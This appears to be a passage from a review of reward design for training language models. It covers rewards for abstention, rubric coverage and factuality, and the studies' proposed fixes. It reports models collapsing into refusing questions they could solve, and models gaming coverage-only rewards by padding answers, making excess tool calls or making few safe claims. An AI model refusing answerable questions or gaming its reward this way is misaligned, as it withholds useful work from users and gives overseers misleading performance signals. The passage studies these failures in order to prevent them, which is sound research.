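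In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve after fewer than ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again. The proofs assume a simplified model of how a network decides whether to answer, and some don't apply to ordinary language models, so the experiments matter more than the theory here.

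The training method can also change the effective penalty for wrong answers. A common version of GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same question. If a model refuses seven times out of eight, the one answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty the developer chose. A penalty of 4 then acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 80% to 50%.

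Che and colleagues propose separating the choice of an answer from the decision to show it. During training, the model always answers and states its confidence, with separate rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence. Afterwards, the user sees only answers whose confidence passes a threshold. This brings back a filter, this time using confidence scores the model has learned to give.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple test for whether rewarding refusals is likely to make a model collapse into refusing. The model is at risk if the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for a right answer multiplied by the model's success rate before training. Their model was right on 70% of the grade-school maths problems it attempted, so a refusal worth more than 0.7 of a right answer puts it at risk. They tried seven set-ups, one of them on these problems, and no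 run collapsed if attempting had the higher expected reward at the start. Some runs where refusing had a slightly higher expected reward also avoided collapse, because the model improved quickly enough to make attempts worthwhile.

The reward should sometimes teach a model to decline more often. On a hard logic puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers answered wrongly 48.4% of the time and correctly 40.6%. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 7.8% and the model declined 70.3% of the time. With a penalty of 5, it always declined. Both results are reasonable on this puzzle, because a model that is right less than half the time should decline under either penalty.

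A single reward for refusing can't suit both easy and hard questions, though. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets this reward separately for each question, at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. Answering then earns a higher reward on average whenever that chance is above 50%. During training, the method also lowers the reward for refusing if the model starts refusing too much.

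### Rewarding completeness alone

A reward that measures only completeness has the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies training with rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer covers, so extra text can't lower the reward and might raise it by covering another item.

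They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions with this reward. The answers became nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. One reply to a question about coughs and allergies closed with "Stay well!" and a signature, then continued with an additional note, a more detailed version and further medication advice.

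The same thing happens with tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to call chemistry software and rewarded it only for including the right calls. The model made 18 calls per question when about three were needed, so its recall was 98% but its precision was 20%. In 97% of cases, it used up its allowance without answering the question. Adding precision to the reward solved the problem.

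Ryu and colleagues' remedy, FORK, also adds precision, but it counts a unit of the answer (about a sentence) only if the unit is both correct and necessary. A language model notes which units help to cover each rubric item, and those units share the item's one credit equally. A unit is necessary if its credits add up to at least a threshold that the language model sets.

Suppose a rubric for the cough question requires an answer to say that allergies can cause coughing and to name the medicines that help. If one sentence covers the first item, it gets full credit. If four sentences name the same medicines, each gets a quarter of the credit for the second. With a threshold of one half, none of the four would count as necessary, although the first would have counted if the others had not repeated it.

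The reward combines this precision P with the rubric coverage R:

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F-score, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. The results on medical questions were:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Preferred to the untrained model | Preferred on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
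| Coverage, with two rubric items against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

FORK keeps most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long. With β = 1.25, coverage rises to 35.8%, the same as with the coverage reward, and precision is still 49.0%. Adding a rubric item against padding hardly helped, because a model can fail one item and more than make up for it by covering several others.

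How the two scores are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used a plain average of precision and coverage, coverage fell to 26.2%, because a gain in precision could make up for a loss in coverage. An F-score is low if either score is low.

FORK's advantage over the judge's overall preference is small in the last two columns and clearer in coverage. FORK improved on the untrained model mainly by making the answers more complete without adding many errors. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of FORK's answers at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the coverage reward. Language models did all the grading, so it is unknown whether patients or doctors would agree.

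### Rewarding what the model already knows

Rubrics need a person or another model to decide what a good answer contains. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead draws this content from the model being trained. Before training, its method, KLCF, has the model answer each question eight times, checks the claims against Wikipedia, and keeps the important supported ones as a checklist of about eleven facts.

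The reward has three main parts. The first is the share of the checklist that the new answer states correctly. The second is the same share calculated only over the items the answer states correctly or contradicts, so omitted items don't lower it. If an answer gets six of eleven items right, contradicts one and omits four, the two shares are 6/11 and 6/7. The third part, truthfulness, covers everything else the answer says. A separate small model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the reward uses the average. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

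Li and colleagues varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki, like LongFact, is a set of prompts for long answers.

| Main parts of the reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Preferred on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
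| Both, half the weight on truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the best FActScore by a wide margin but cut recall almost in half. The average truth of an answer's claims is a form of precision, which favors making a few safe claims, and training on it taught the model to do so. Training on the checklist alone slightly lowered precision on LongWiki. Training on both raised precision by about 12 points and left recall slightly above its starting level. The preference rates are less impressive than they look because the untrained model had not yet learned to follow instructions and was easy to beat.

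A fairer comparison starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions. Training this model on FActScore alone produced answers that the judge preferred only 29.6% of the time on LongFact. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised this to 70.3%, and KLCF reached 79.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding quantity in any form, and counting claims is much simpler than building checklists.

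KLCF also limits completeness to what the model could already say. If none of the eight original answers mentions an important fact, the checklist won't include it, and the trained model loses no reward by leaving it out.
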